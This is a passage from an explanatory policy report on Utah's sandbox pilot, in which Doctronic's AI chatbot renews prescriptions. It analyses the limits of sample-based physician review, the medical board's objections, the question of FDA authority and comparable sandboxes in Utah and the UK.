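The bound may be much weaker for individual drugs. The inflammation and pain class in the signed agreement contains 50 entries, including the allergy tablet cetirizine and the steroid prednisone, which can cause serious harm if taken for too long. If prednisone made up 2% of the renewals in that class, physicians would have reviewed about five prednisone renewals before the whole class advanced. Five renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 45%.

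The May memorandum addresses part of this problem by proposing separate rules for some drugs. The chatbot would never renew a short, tapering course of steroids on its own, and patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that. For three blood thinners, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, recent medication changes and planned procedures before each renewal, and refer any patient who answered yes. These rules would protect patients on the riskier drugs even if few of them take part in the pilot.

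Phase three depends on sampling, which is slow to find rare errors. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and two are dangerously wrong, a 10% monthly sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample has about a 10% chance. Over a year, the 10% sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. But if reviewers recognised only 30% of the errors they saw, the chance of finding any in a year would be about 52%.

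The signed agreement names measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving between phases. The state has since been stricter with other companies. For a pilot of psychiatric refills, the Utah Department of Commerce requires over 98% agreement in the first 250 requests and over 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement rate of 91%, or 97% by a more generous count, would fall short of the first threshold if both pilots count agreement the same way.

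### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical board learned about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 board members called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Associated Press dates the letter to March, perhaps because the head of the AI office discussed the pilot with the board at a meeting that month.

The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether the patient has developed side effects or started another medicine that interacts with it. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the example of someone on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer.

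The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every renewal first. It added that practising medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the AI had to ask about most of the things the board had listed. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

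The reply answers the objection only for phase one. The pilot is meant to find out whether the state can withdraw prior review, so prior review can't also be the reason to think the later phases are safe. The state would need to show that the chatbot's questions catch the changes a physician would, and that patients answer those questions accurately.

Supporters can reasonably reply that doing nothing also has risks. The May memorandum cites an estimate linking 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. A renewal that takes minutes could prevent some missed doses, but patients miss doses for many reasons, and the pilot has no comparison group. In its three-month update, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It had planned most of those measurements for later phases.

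The criticism changed the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide and adding the extra checks for blood thinners and steroids. The state also set up a working group with the medical board, which now comments on new proposals. These improvements came mainly from people reading the drug list rather than from the sandbox's measurements.

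### The open question of federal authority

Utah can waive only its own rules, so the FDA could still require authorisation if Doctronic's software counts as a medical device. The federal exemption for decision-support software covers recommendations to health professionals, but Doctronic's chatbot questions patients and is meant eventually to send prescriptions without a professional's prior approval.

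Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. In January, according to Becker's Hospital Review, the FDA declined to comment and described the issue as outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might defer to the state or later decide that the product needed authorisation. By July an FDA spokesperson would say only that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central.

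No court appears to have ruled on the question. In practice the federal government has left supervision to Utah, so the pilot's safety depends heavily on how well the state checks the company's data.

### Other sandboxes

Utah has approved several other clinical pilots. One lets an AI system from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and recommend creams, which goes further than renewing an existing prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription at first. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should stop it from prescribing. A severe adverse event would return every case to prior review. These conditions are clearer than Doctronic's original ones, but the office has not published results for patients.

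Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, launched the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out how its existing rules should apply to AI. Two of the four products in the first round used language models. One, from Philips, drafted the concluding summary of a radiology report, and the other, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, used medical guidelines to answer clinicians' questions.

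The MHRA published its findings from that round in 2025. They mostly cover what evidence a manufacturer should provide, including how to measure invented content, what explanation a clinician needs and how to monitor a product after release. This work could prevent harm by improving the tests that every later product has to pass. But the Airlock did not follow patients to see whether the products helped or hurt them, and taking part did not count as approval.

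| Sandbox | Patient outcomes | Evidence about the product | Regulator's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, Doctronic | Incident reports, with no comparison group | Agreement with the company's physicians | Revised drug list, phases and liability terms |
| Utah, psychiatric refills | No published results | Minimum agreement rates, with no published results | Numerical conditions for reducing review |
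| Utah, Nolla Health | No published results | Minimum agreement rate, with no published results | Conditions for AI that starts a treatment |
| UK, AI Airlock | Not measured | Methods for testing invented content and explanations | Main purpose of the programme |

Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them. None of these appears to have published results on the safety of a language model in patient care.
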